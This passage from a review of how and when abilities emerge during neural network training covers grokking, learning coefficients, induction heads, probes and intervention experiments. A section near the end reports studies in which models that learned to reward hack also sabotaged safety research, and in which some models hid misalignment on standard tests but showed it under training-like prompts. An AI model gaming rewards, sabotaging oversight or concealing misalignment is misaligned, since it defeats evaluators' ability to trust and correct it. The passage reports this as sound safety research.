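Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output made the loss much higher, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. Nanda and colleagues turned these two tests into progress measures, which are quantities measured inside the network that change before or during a transition in behaviour. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the rotation method improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those five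 frequencies are removed from the output. Memorised answers are spread over many frequencies and mostly survive the removal, so excluded loss rises as the network shifts from memorisation to rotation.

| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Still high |
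| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The sudden improvement therefore came after the network had built the rotation method, while it was losing its memorised answers. Rotation solves the problem with smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, the networks didn't grok. Dating the ability by held-out accuracy would place the start of the mechanism about 8,000 epochs too late.

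Barez and colleagues cite similar evidence from a 2025 study of factual recall by Zucchet and colleagues. In that study, attention circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau, and performance improved rapidly afterwards. But the two losses in the grokking study apply only to that study's task, and finding the mechanism behind them took a lot of manual work. Nanda and colleagues also say that their measures can't predict when the jump will come.

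### The local learning coefficient

Researchers can also look for internal changes without knowing the mechanism. The local learning coefficient, written λ, measures how precisely a network's weights must be set to keep its loss low. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers models in which many weight settings give the same predictions.

Start from weights at a minimum of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks,

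V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c and m are constants that matter less than λ. Ignoring the logarithm, halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ. If the loss depends on one weight w and rises as w², the volume is 2√ε and λ is 1/2. If the loss rises as w⁴, the bottom is flatter and λ is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. A low coefficient therefore means that the weights can change in many ways without harming the predictions, and researchers often treat λ as a measure of the network's complexity.

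Nobody can compute that volume directly for a transformer. Instead, researchers start at the checkpoint's weights w\* and take many small random steps that favour low loss and stay nearby. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × [average loss along the way − loss at w\*]

Here n is the number of examples, and β sets how strongly the steps favour low loss. If the loss surface nearby is flat, the steps barely raise the loss, so the estimate is low.

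*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tracked this estimate in two small transformers. One was a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million parameters. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned regression. Each of its prompts contained pairs of inputs and outputs that followed a hidden linear rule, and the model had to predict the next output. The researchers placed a boundary wherever the coefficient's curve briefly levelled off, which gave five stages in each run. They then looked for changes in behaviour or structure that matched these stages.

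| Model | Steps | Matching change |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Learned which token tends to follow which |
| Language | 900–6,500 | Learned common phrases of three or four tokens and began to use token positions |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Formed heads that attend to the previous token |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Formed induction heads and improved at in-context learning |
| Language | After 17,000 | None found |
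| Regression | 0–1,000 | Learned the best guess that ignores the examples in the prompt |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learned to use the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | Got worse on unusually large inputs, while many weights in the last normalisation layer fell to zero |
| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | The same changes continued and spread to earlier layers |
| Regression | After 320,000 | None found |

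In the language model, this separates the formation of previous-token heads from the formation of the induction heads that depend on them, which a test of in-context learning would show as one step. Hoogland and colleagues also found that these heads began to work together during the second stage, before any measurable change in attention patterns or output.

The match is looser than it appears in the table. The stages cover the whole run, so every change has to fall within one of them, and changes that begin or end at a boundary are better evidence. The language model's predictions were closest to the two-token statistics at around step 900, where the first stage ends. But previous-token attention began to increase in some heads during the second stage and was still increasing in the fourth. Other seeds gave similar divisions, which supports using the coefficient to identify stages.

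Singular learning theory offers a reason to expect stages. In Bayesian inference, the preferred solution is roughly the one with the lowest value of nL + λ log n, where n is the number of examples, L is the solution's loss and λ is its learning coefficient. Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one and a coefficient 10 higher. The simple solution is preferred until n reaches about 9,100, and the complex one is preferred after that. Hoogland and colleagues use this only as an analogy, because gradient descent isn't Bayesian inference. The coefficient also rises at the switch in this example, but the measured coefficient fell in the language model's third stage and the regression model's third and fourth. Neither this account nor the theory of saddle-to-saddle dynamics explains those falls.

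The coefficient doesn't necessarily give early warning either. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* reports that the coefficient rose at the same time as accuracy. In the smallest model, a different measure, the effective number of dimensions that the network's internal vectors occupy, collapsed before the model learned each of its eight tasks.

### Separate curves for single heads

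In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) calculated a coefficient for each attention head in the same kind of two-layer language model, varying only that head's weights. They reused the five stages from the earlier paper.

The heads' curves started out similar and then diverged. When the researchers clustered the curves by shape, the groups matched a separate classification based on what each head does. The types were previous-token heads, a current-token head, induction heads, and a remainder that mostly helped predict common phrases. In the second layer, heads that had memorised more phrases ended with higher coefficients than heads that followed a simple rule, such as induction.

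The model's two induction heads finished with nearly the same coefficient, but one had a clearly higher coefficient when the researchers measured it on computer code alone. The researchers removed the heads and found that this one mattered more for repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters. The two heads also developed in-context learning at different times, so even the induction stage contains at least two changes.

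A third change overlapped with it. First-layer heads that had predicted simple phrases by themselves began to lose the ability to predict some of them and to pass information to second-layer heads, which helped the model close nested brackets. The coefficient for the whole model did not show this reorganisation as a separate stage.

A weakness of both papers is that λ is defined at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training usually isn't at one. The true value of λ is also unknown for transformers. Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of their estimates more than the exact values, and the ranking is enough for comparing heads.

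### Following features from checkpoint to checkpoint

An attention head can do several jobs, so some researchers instead track features, which are recurring patterns that sparse autoencoders identify. One feature might appear whenever the text contains a plural noun. A sparse autoencoder learns a set of directions and rebuilds each internal vector from a few of them. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) applied sparse autoencoders across checkpoints, layers and model sizes. They report that features for particular topics emerge at clear thresholds in training time and model size.

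However, *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out that dictionaries trained with different seeds learn partly different features, so matching features across checkpoints is error-prone when each checkpoint has its own dictionary. A crosscoder avoids this by fitting one dictionary to all the checkpoints at once, so features don't need to be matched. Each feature has a separate vector at each checkpoint, and the length of that vector shows how strongly the feature is present.

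*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Some features existed in the untrained network and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, when features also turned almost 90 degrees from their earlier directions. After that, some features grew abruptly and others slowly, and most lasted.

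More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing. The complexity scores came from another language model, which rated 100 features from 1 to 5.

In the larger Pythia model, features that respond to the previous token emerged between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features mostly emerged between steps 10,000 and 100,000, or roughly 20 to 200 billion tokens. Yet Xu found at least three induction heads in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia at 6 billion tokens. Both results can be right, because an induction head is a general mechanism for copying, while each induction feature responds to particular repeated text. The measured onset of induction therefore depends on whether researchers track heads or features.

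To connect features with an ability, Ge and colleagues tested the smaller model on sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb has to agree with "teachers", not "desk". Features for plural nouns emerged first, followed by features that mark the end of the phrase between the noun and the verb. Removing a few dozen features disrupted performance, and a few dozen alone were enough to recover it. The largest contributor changed among three features over the run, so the network kept changing how it performed the task after first learning it.

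*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found changes inside the network even after accuracy had levelled off. Features that had responded to particular tokens came to respond to whole groups, such as nouns formed from verbs. A network can therefore keep changing while its test score stays flat, and some of those changes may never produce a new ability.

### Induction heads and attention sinks

Attention sinks and induction heads are easy to confuse because both are heads that put most of their weight on one earlier token, and both form in the middle layers. But an induction head attends to a token based on its content, while a sink always attends to the first token.

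Xu tracked induction and attention sinks in three models with about a billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which sends each token through only some of its parameters. Xu fed the models random sequences with repeated pairs of tokens and divided each head's attention to a target position by its average attention elsewhere. A ratio of at least 50 at the correct position counted as induction, and a ratio of at least 30 at the first token counted as a sink.

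| First checkpoint with | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more induction heads | 6 billion tokens | 23 billion | 20 billion |
| Sinks in at least 10% of heads | 6 billion | 264 billion | 41 billion |
| Sinks in at least 50% of heads | 300 billion | 264 billion | 419 billion |

Xu concludes that the two transitions are 10 to 20 times apart in tokens in OLMo and OLMoE. That figure uses the point at which half of the heads are sinks. With the 10% criterion, the gap in OLMoE is only about twofold, and Pythia reaches both milestones at the same checkpoint. The gap in OLMo is still about elevenfold, but 7.4% of its heads were already sinks at 117 billion tokens, so a 5% criterion would reduce the gap to fivefold. OLMoE's first public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens, so its induction heads may have formed much earlier than the table shows.

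The paper is also inconsistent about when sinks begin in OLMo. The text reports the first one at 10 billion tokens, but the tables show none at 23 or 52 billion. The paper has good evidence that the two changes are separate in OLMo, but the size of the gap between them is much less certain.

Xu calculated how many dimensions each head's output effectively uses, but this measure doesn't tell the two apart. In Pythia's strongest induction head, it rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens. The head's induction ratio was still only 3.9 at 1.07 billion tokens and had passed 50 by the next checkpoint, at 6.3 billion. The measure also rose early in heads that became sinks. A rise can therefore show that a head is specialising, but researchers have to examine the head's attention to find out in what.

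The induction heads also changed. In each model, of all the heads that were among the first to pass the test or that passed it at the end, only about a third were in both groups. In OLMoE, the two strongest early induction heads fell from ratios of 165 and 156 to 3 and 1. Some early induction heads turned into sinks, and removing them made no difference to induction. Others turned into heads that find repeated tokens, and these still mattered for induction. Counting induction heads at each checkpoint could therefore make an ability seem to fade when it has only moved to other parts of the network.

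### Abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) argue in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* that a model can have an ability before ordinary prompts bring it out. They trained image generators on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which the models had never seen.

With ordinary prompts, some of the five runs reached nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 steps, while others never succeeded. The researchers then tried adding or subtracting the internal components for a concept such as "blue", and separately tried exaggerating the colour in the prompt, for example by requesting a higher blue value than normal. Both methods worked in all five runs from about step 6,000.

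Pushing the network towards blue failed at checkpoints before about step 6,000, so the researchers' intervention alone can't explain the ability. Something in the network must have changed around then. Putting the finished model's prompt-reading module into earlier checkpoints also worked from about that step, provided the finished model responded to ordinary prompts. This suggests that the later steps mainly taught the model to connect prompts with an ability it already had.

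In a test with photographs of faces, the training data contained no women with hats. Changes inside the model could produce this combination from about step 500,000, but ordinary prompts for it still failed after 2 million steps. An evaluator who used only ordinary prompts would therefore record no onset. Park and colleagues contrast the sudden emergence of the hidden ability in their models with grokking, where the mechanism grows gradually. They acknowledge that most of their data were synthetic and that real concepts are often more complicated than independent choices of colour and size.

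Later studies found related gaps in language models, mostly by using probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal vectors. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* reports that probes could extract the right answer before the model could produce it on all eight tasks and at every model size. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), researchers altered a 32-billion-parameter model's internal activity at one of several locations and asked the model which one. After 8.4 billion training tokens, a probe identified the location 98.3% of the time, while the model did so 11.1% of the time, no better than chance. The finished base model answered correctly 89.6% of the time.

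That gap is much weaker evidence for a hidden ability than Park and colleagues' interventions are. The probe learns from examples, so it may learn to do something the model can't. On an untrained network, the same kind of probe got 37.2% right, compared with 11.3% when the researchers shuffled the labels. That network can't have learned to recognise the alteration, so some of the information must be available because the network passes its inputs along.

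The gap between what a probe can decode and what the model answers can also persist. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) examined questions with six possible answers that a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model got wrong. Over training, the number of cases where a probe was right but the model assigned the correct answer a probability below one in six rose from 64 to 147. The researchers chose the probe's layer separately at each checkpoint and couldn't match individual questions between checkpoints, so the counts don't show how the results for any one question changed.

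*Lagged Coupling* (2026) combined probes with interventions on the output, using six model sizes and eight checkpoints. Its main finding is that probes can read internal representations before those representations causally affect the output. If so, a probe's success would show when the information appears in the network, and the model would become able to use it only later.

### Choosing a measure after seeing the curve

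With enough measures, some internal change will happen at about the same time as almost any jump in behaviour. Suppose a curve has four turning points, and a researcher counts a match when another measure has a turning point within a window around one of them. If each window covers 5% of the time axis and the windows don't overlap, an unrelated measure with one turning point at a random time has a 20% chance of matching. A researcher who tries ten such measures has an 89% chance of at least one match.

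This problem affects the studies of grokking and of the local learning coefficient differently. Nanda and colleagues chose their five frequencies by studying the finished network, so restricted loss had to end up low, and only the timing of its fall is informative. Their case is still strong, because removing those frequencies harms the network's performance and excluded loss rises while the ordinary training loss stays flat. Hoogland and colleagues drew their boundaries from a measure that isn't tied to any task, which leaves less room for fitting. But they had to decide how much to smooth the curve and how flat a stretch must be to count as a plateau, and they searched for matching changes afterwards.

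Barez and colleagues say that nearly all the evidence for early internal signs is retrospective, and that nobody has used the local learning coefficient to predict a transition before it happened. They also warn against expecting every sharp change in behaviour to have a sharp internal counterpart. In controlled experiments by Singh and colleagues (2024), many heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour, and their contributions added up to an abrupt improvement.

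Controls can rule out some false matches. Xu measured attention to randomly chosen targets at five Pythia checkpoints and found that 99% of the ratios were below about 2, compared with the 50 required for induction. A few random targets gave ratios in the hundreds, though, so a single head that passes the threshold is weak evidence. For probes, an untrained network serves as a similar baseline.

For a stricter test, researchers would choose the measure, the threshold and the expected delay using one run, then apply them to a new run before anyone looks at its test scores. This would be hard with restricted loss, because a new network may settle on different frequencies, and researchers would have to identify them before it finished training. By contrast, the learning coefficient and the number of dimensions in a head's output can be calculated at any checkpoint without knowing what the finished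 network will do.

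## Testing whether two abilities share a cause

When two scores rise at the same point in training, one change inside the network may have improved both, or two unrelated changes may have coincided. The network may also have needed one ability before it could learn the other. All three can produce the same pair of curves, so researchers have to alter one ability and see whether the other changes.

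To find out whether a network needs one change before it can make another, researchers have to intervene during training. If removing an attention head makes a trained model worse, the model now relies on that head, but it might have learned the ability without it. Chen and colleagues compare such parts to the human tailbone, which has lost its original use.

### Suppressing one of the changes

In Chen and colleagues' BERT runs, the loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. During this drop, attention heads began to attend to grammatically related words, and then grammar scores began to rise. Both changes also appeared on continuous scores, so right-or-wrong marking didn't create them. The order suggests that the attention structure makes the grammatical ability possible, although across 25 published BERT models with different seeds, those with more of this structure were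 no better at grammar.

To test the connection, Chen and colleagues trained new models with an extra term in the loss:

L = prediction loss + λ Σ γ(x, y)

The sum runs over pairs of grammatically related words, and γ(x, y) is the largest attention weight that any head places between the two. A positive λ penalises this kind of attention, and a negative λ rewards it. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

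| Intervention | Prediction loss | Grammar accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 74% |
| Penalty throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Reward throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalty for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

In the grammar test, the model chooses between two sentences, so guessing would score 50%. The ordinary model scored 24 points above that, and the penalty removed about 7 of those points. These scores support the conclusion that the structure helps but the network can learn much of the grammar without it. Chen and colleagues make the stronger claim that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar.

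The penalty also made the model worse at predicting words, but that alone isn't enough to explain its lower grammar score. The model with the reward had an even higher loss and scored as well on grammar as the ordinary one. This result also shows that adding more of the structure doesn't improve grammar, which could explain why the 25 published models showed no correlation, if all of them already had enough.

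The best evidence that grammatical ability depends on the attention structure comes from timing. Chen and colleagues lifted the penalty at different steps, which moved the onset of the attention structure, and the rise in grammatical ability still came after it each time. If the two changes had merely coincided, moving one should not have moved the other.

The penalty that suppressed grammatical attention also caused an early drop in the loss, starting around step 6,000. Chen and colleagues attribute this drop to a competing strategy that makes more use of distant words. Models did worst when the researchers lifted the penalty during the drop. When they lifted it much later, grammatical attention never rose abruptly. The effect of suppressing a mechanism can therefore depend on what the network learns in its place.

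### When the second ability appears anyway

Suppressing one ability can also show that it is largely independent of another. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, not just in copying repeated text, and that this holds in large models too. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing most of the benefit of copying during training.

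Researchers trained a model with a billion parameters on 41.7 billion tokens, using Pythia's settings. They left the second token of a neighbouring pair out of the loss whenever that pair had already occurred in the same text. This excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the loss, and induction heads no longer formed abruptly. Only one of the model's 128 heads at some point put more than 80% of its attention on the token that induction would copy, compared with 12 in an ordinary model. At the end of training, the model's accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's.

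The researchers then gave both models tasks whose answers can't come from copying. One prompt pairs Greece with Athens and China with Beijing, then gives Egypt, and the model must answer Cairo. Over 34 such tasks, the new model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary one 20.6%. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one can appear among the examples by chance. When the researchers excluded those cases, the new model scored 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%, and both began to improve at similar points in training.

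So this kind of in-context learning did not require the jump in induction to happen first. The new model's higher score on the stricter test is harder to interpret. Copying an answer from the examples is always wrong on that test, so the ordinary model may score lower because it copies too often, even if it learns the tasks equally well.

Leaving out a third of the tokens might have harmed copying simply by giving the network less to learn from. To check, Şahin and colleagues trained another model with the same number of tokens left out at random. After 5,000 steps, it continued 93.5% of the random sequences correctly, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the model whose omitted tokens were chosen to make copying less useful. The choice of tokens clearly mattered more than the number left out.

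The experiment weakened copying without eliminating it, so it can't rule out that a small amount of induction is enough to help with other tasks. The main comparison also used one seed per condition, although two more seeds and a larger model showed similar trends.

The result also changes how to read Olsson and colleagues' in-context learning score, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. When Şahin and colleagues calculated this score only on tokens that copying couldn't predict, the ordinary model showed no sudden shift. The jump in the original score came mainly from copying, which hid the more gradual improvement on other tokens.

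### Transplanting attention patterns

Researchers can also work in the other direction, by giving an early network part of a later one. Baherwani and colleagues did this with the Pythia runs in which they had found onsets scattered across training. They searched each run separately for the first checkpoint at which the right token was the model's top choice. They compared it with the checkpoint before it, usually 1,000 steps earlier:

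1. Run a prompt through the later checkpoint and record each head's attention pattern.
2. Run the same prompt through the earlier checkpoint, but replace one head's pattern with the later one. Leave all the model's weights unchanged.
3. Measure how much this raises the probability of the right token, and rank the heads by the increase.
4. Replace the patterns of the top 16 heads together.

Baherwani and colleagues first excluded heads that were turning into attention sinks. The tasks included continuing a repeated sequence, continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people a sentence refers to. Replacing the attention patterns recovered most of the gap in probability between the two checkpoints, although they show this only in plots, without percentages. Replacing the patterns of fewer heads recovered less, so these abilities depended on several heads at once.

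The rest of the earlier checkpoint's network could therefore already produce the answer once attention went to the right tokens. But the transplanted patterns come from the same prompt, so they direct attention to the tokens that matter, which in a copying task include the answer. The researchers also chose the heads using the prompt on which they measured the recovery. Choosing heads on some prompts and testing them on others would be stricter.

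The same method could test whether two abilities share a part. Researchers would use prompts for one ability to find the important heads, transplant those heads' patterns on prompts for the second ability, and check whether the second ability's score also rises. Baherwani and colleagues made a simpler comparison, between prompts for the same copying task. In seven runs of the 410-million-parameter model, the lists of 16 important heads for two prompts shared 2 to 10 heads. The average was about 6, whereas random lists would share one or two.

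The model often learned to answer different copying prompts at different steps. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that one circuit may do the copying while others detect when to copy. So abilities that emerge at different steps don't necessarily use different mechanisms.

For ordinary text, nobody knows the right attention pattern. Baherwani and colleagues avoided this problem with their task of sixteen output bits, where each row of a table lists the inputs that determine one output. Each sudden drop in the loss happens when the model learns one row. During one drop, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two heads together went from attending almost evenly to concentrating on that row's inputs. With other seeds, the model learned the rows in a different order.

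When the researchers pushed every head's attention towards the correct inputs from the start, the network learned the whole table almost immediately, without plateaus. In a harder version with eight inputs per row instead of three, the network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without this help, but finished in under 1,000 with it. Finding the right inputs therefore delayed every row, as in the experiments on the attention bottleneck.

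The researchers helped with all sixteen rows at once, so the result shows that the rows share a kind of obstacle. It doesn't show that they are a single ability, where learning one row helps with another. Helping with only one row and watching the other fifteen would test that.

### Holding parts of the network fixed

A single jump can also contain several changes. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) separated them with a method called clamping. They forced one part of the computation to give its ideal result from the first step of training, and let the network learn the rest.

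The model was a two-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer. Each prompt showed two labeled handwritten characters, then a third character that matched one of them. The labels changed at random from prompt to prompt, so the model had to find the match and copy its label. It first learned to choose between the two labels in the prompt, which gave 50% accuracy. After a plateau, induction heads formed and accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

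A small calculation shows why clamping reveals hidden parts. Suppose the network's output is the product of three numbers, abc, and the target is 1. Gradient descent on ½(1 − abc)² changes a at the rate

da/dt = bc(1 − abc)

If all three numbers start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01. Fixing c at 1 raises it to about 0.1, but a and b still slow each other's growth, so the plateau remains. Fixing b at 1 as well raises the rate to 0.9. The plateau disappears, and a slows down only as it approaches the target. If a plateau remains after researchers clamp one part, at least two of the other parts are probably still limiting each other's growth.

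Singh and colleagues applied this to a network with only one working head in the second layer:

| Part that works from the start | Loss while the network learns the rest |
|---|---|
| None | Plateau, then a drop |
| First-layer attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| The whole first-layer step | Plateau, then a drop less than half as long |
| Copying the label | Short plateau, then a quick drop |
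| The first-layer step and copying | Nearly smooth fall |
| Finding the match, including the first-layer step | Smooth fall |

They concluded that the jump comes from three parts learning together: the first-layer step that records the previous token, the matching in the second layer, and the copying of the label.

Matching and copying respond to different features of the data. Matching took longer to learn when there were more kinds of characters, and copying took longer when there were more possible labels, but neither change slowed the other part. In the full network, either change delayed the jump. Two abilities that both appear late could therefore be delayed by different parts of the same circuit.

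Progress measures can miss these differences. When Singh and colleagues clamped matching to be perfect from the start of training, copying showed no plateau of its own. But when they took checkpoints from an ordinary run and gave each one perfect matching, so that only copying could cause errors, the loss still dropped abruptly over the run. In an ordinary run, the network learns copying while the other parts are still weak, which slows its learning.

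Singh and colleagues also found that removing a single head from a finished network can make that head look irrelevant to an ability when it isn't. Removing the strongest second-layer head lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, because the other heads made up for it, yet that head alone could reach 98% accuracy.

Clamping requires researchers to know the mechanism well enough to supply its ideal result. It can also change more than they intend. When Singh and colleagues forced every first-layer head to attend to the previous token, learning became much slower, perhaps because some of those heads normally help with copying. Their network was also tiny, and nobody has identified the parts behind most abilities of large language models in comparable detail.

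### Changing the training signal

Researchers have recently studied whether training one unwanted behaviour produces others during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. A model that exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task is reward hacking. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that models that learned to reward hack on coding tasks also began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research. When the training prompt described the hacking as acceptable, models still learned to hack but didn't develop the other misbehaviour.

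Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both findings with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained it five times under each condition, for 24 steps, and measured misalignment with simulated scenarios unrelated to the coding tasks. The misalignment score rose only in runs where the model learned to hack, and it rose along with the hacking rate, which climbed to about 100%. Removing the flaws in the scoring also left models less misaligned. With the changed prompt, models that hacked scored about the same on misalignment as models that never did.

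The misalignment score also levelled off once hacking reached 100%, but this adds little evidence of a link, because any side effect of training would level off at that point. This kind of training compares the rewards for several attempts at the same problem. Once every attempt earns full marks by hacking, the rewards no longer differ and the weights almost stop changing.

Jose and Stastny suggest that the model already associates reward hacking with bad behaviour from its original training text. To see whether such an association can connect two behaviours, they created a new association by training the model on about 19,000 invented documents that described reward hackers as consequentialists, people who judge actions by their results. After the model learned to hack, it gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Without the documents, learning to hack made no meaningful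 difference to those answers.

Breaking an existing association was harder. Training on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable made the model describe it more favourably. But after learning to hack, these models scored 0.37 to 0.55 on misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for hacking models not trained on the documents. A model's statements about a behaviour are therefore a poor guide to what else will change when it learns that behaviour.

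The link also varies between models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a similar experiment with four open models. All four learned to hack when their prompts described the flaws, but misalignment rose inconsistently, and barely at all in the largest model. Even the runs the researchers single out as the most misaligned in this setting averaged only about 4–6% misalignment across the tests, with much higher rates in one or two scenarios. Contrary to Anthropic's result, a prompt that encouraged hacking gave the highest average misalignment, but Golechha and colleagues acknowledge that low rates and wide error bars make this hard to interpret.

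A changed prompt may also hide misalignment instead of preventing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on examples of bad behaviour paired with prompts that made it seem acceptable. The models behaved well on standard tests but badly when the test prompts resembled the training prompts, sometimes even when the test prompts meant the opposite. In a related experiment, they trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversations. It then gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 25% of the time when a prompt asked for answers in a code format.

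These experiments trained models with fixed examples rather than reinforcement learning. The problem was smaller but still present when the examples came from the model itself or included reasoning. An evaluator who sees hacking rise while misalignment stays flat should therefore repeat the misalignment tests with prompts that resemble the training tasks.

### A decision table for two coinciding curves

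Suppose abilities A and B both emerge at step 10,000 in ordinary runs. Researchers can hold back the mechanism behind one of them until step 20,000, or supply A's mechanism early. Each explanation predicts different onsets:

| Intervention | One shared change | Two changes that coincide | A enables B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back A until step 20,000 | Both after 20,000 | A after 20,000, B at 10,000 | Both after 20,000 |
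| Hold back B until step 20,000 | Both after 20,000 | A at 10,000, B after 20,000 | A at 10,000, B after 20,000 |
| Supply A's mechanism at step 5,000 | Both at about 5,000 | A at about 5,000, B at 10,000 | A at about 5,000, B between 5,000 and 10,000 |

If abilities A and B both emerge at step 10,000, they may share a mechanism, A may enable B, or the timing may be a coincidence. Reliably telling these apart can take two interventions. Researchers first delay A. If B still emerges at step 10,000, the timing was a coincidence. If B is delayed too, they then delay B. A will also be delayed if the two share a mechanism, but not if A enables B. Researchers have to suppress the mechanism itself, because if they only remove the training examples for A, the network may still learn a shared mechanism from the examples for B.

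Jose and Stastny's results show how to use the table. Removing the flaws in the scoring prevented hacking, and misalignment stayed lower, so hacking and misalignment hadn't merely risen at the same time. Changing the prompt kept misalignment low while hacking still rose, so they weren't a single change. That leaves the last column, which means that learning to hack leads to misalignment under the ordinary prompt.

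Real results are often partial. Chen and colleagues' penalty lowered grammar accuracy without reducing it to chance, which suggests that attention structure is one of several routes to the same ability. Onsets also vary between seeds, so researchers need several runs of each kind before they can treat a shift as an effect of the intervention. Each method also has its own weakness:

| Test | What can mislead | Useful check |
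|---|---|---|
| Suppression | The intervention harms other abilities, or leaves enough of the mechanism to work | Suppress something unrelated to the same degree, and measure how much of the mechanism remains |
| Transplanting | The transplanted part already contains the answer or its location | Choose the part on some prompts and test it on others |
| Holding parts fixed | The fixed part makes the task easier in other ways, or blocks something the network needs | Fix the same part by several different methods |
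| Changing the training signal | The second behaviour appears only in situations that resemble training | Repeat the tests with prompts like those used in training |

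## How far timing varies between runs and can be forecast

If a network learns to copy before it learns to add in one run, the same order may hold in every run with the same settings, or it may depend on that run's starting weights and data order. A single run can't show which, because more checkpoints or test questions only make the measurements of that run more precise.

Researchers therefore have to repeat the run with other seeds. If both orders were equally likely, five runs would all agree about 6% of the time, and ten runs about 0.2% of the time. Ten runs that agree don't rule out exceptions. If the usual order were reversed in a quarter of runs, ten runs would all show the usual order about 6% of the time.

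Researchers also have to compare the two onsets within each run. Suppose ability A emerges at 50 billion tokens on average and ability B at 60 billion, each with a standard deviation of 10 billion. If the onsets vary independently, B emerges first in about 24% of runs. If both onsets shift by the same amount in each run, A always emerges first, even though the two ranges overlap just as much.

Abilities emerge in the same order across seeds in some tasks but not in others. The stages that Todd and colleagues recorded in their algebra task recurred across seeds. Baherwani and colleagues trained a transformer on sixteen output bits, and it learned them in a different order with each seed. Each bit depended on three inputs and appeared in every example, so nothing obvious in the data favored learning one bit before another.

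### Two clusters of outcomes

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. To study variation between seeds, they trained 200 networks at each model size that differed only in their seeds.

At many sizes, some networks could add the longer numbers and others mostly failed, with few in between. As the networks got bigger, the share that succeeded rose gradually, and so did the average score of the successful ones. But the most common score jumped from low to high at one size.

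A simplified example shows how this happens. Suppose successful runs always score 90% and failed runs always score 5%:

| Model size | Chance of success | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 18% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 31% | 5% |
| 3 | 45% | 43% | 5% |
| 4 | 60% | 56% | 90% |
| 5 | 75% | 69% | 90% |

Most published plots show one model per size, which amounts to picking one run at random from all the possible runs at that size. The resulting curve can jump at any size, or jump and then fall back. When Zhao and colleagues plotted single runs this way, some curves showed a sharp breakthrough and others were close to a straight line.

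There was still a size threshold, but it was low. No network with a single layer could add the longer numbers, however wide it was. Successful runs first appeared at three layers when the researchers varied depth, and at two attention heads per layer when they varied width. Success became the usual outcome only at larger sizes. A plot with one model per size can therefore make the minimum size for an ability look much larger than it is.

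Changes in the chance of success can also make performance seem to get worse with size. In a second task, counting, average accuracy fell over some range of sizes because fewer runs succeeded, even though the average among successful runs kept rising.

To check whether exact-match scoring had created the clusters, Zhao and colleagues rescored the addition networks by the highest token loss in each answer, averaged over questions. The two clusters remained under this score, which is continuous but still lets one bad token spoil an answer.

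Training hundreds of large language models would cost too much, so the researchers approximated this with Qwen2.5-0.5B, an already trained model with half a billion parameters. They replaced the weights in its last attention layer and its output layer with random ones, then trained it further on mixtures of news text and practice questions for MMLU, a multiple-choice test. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

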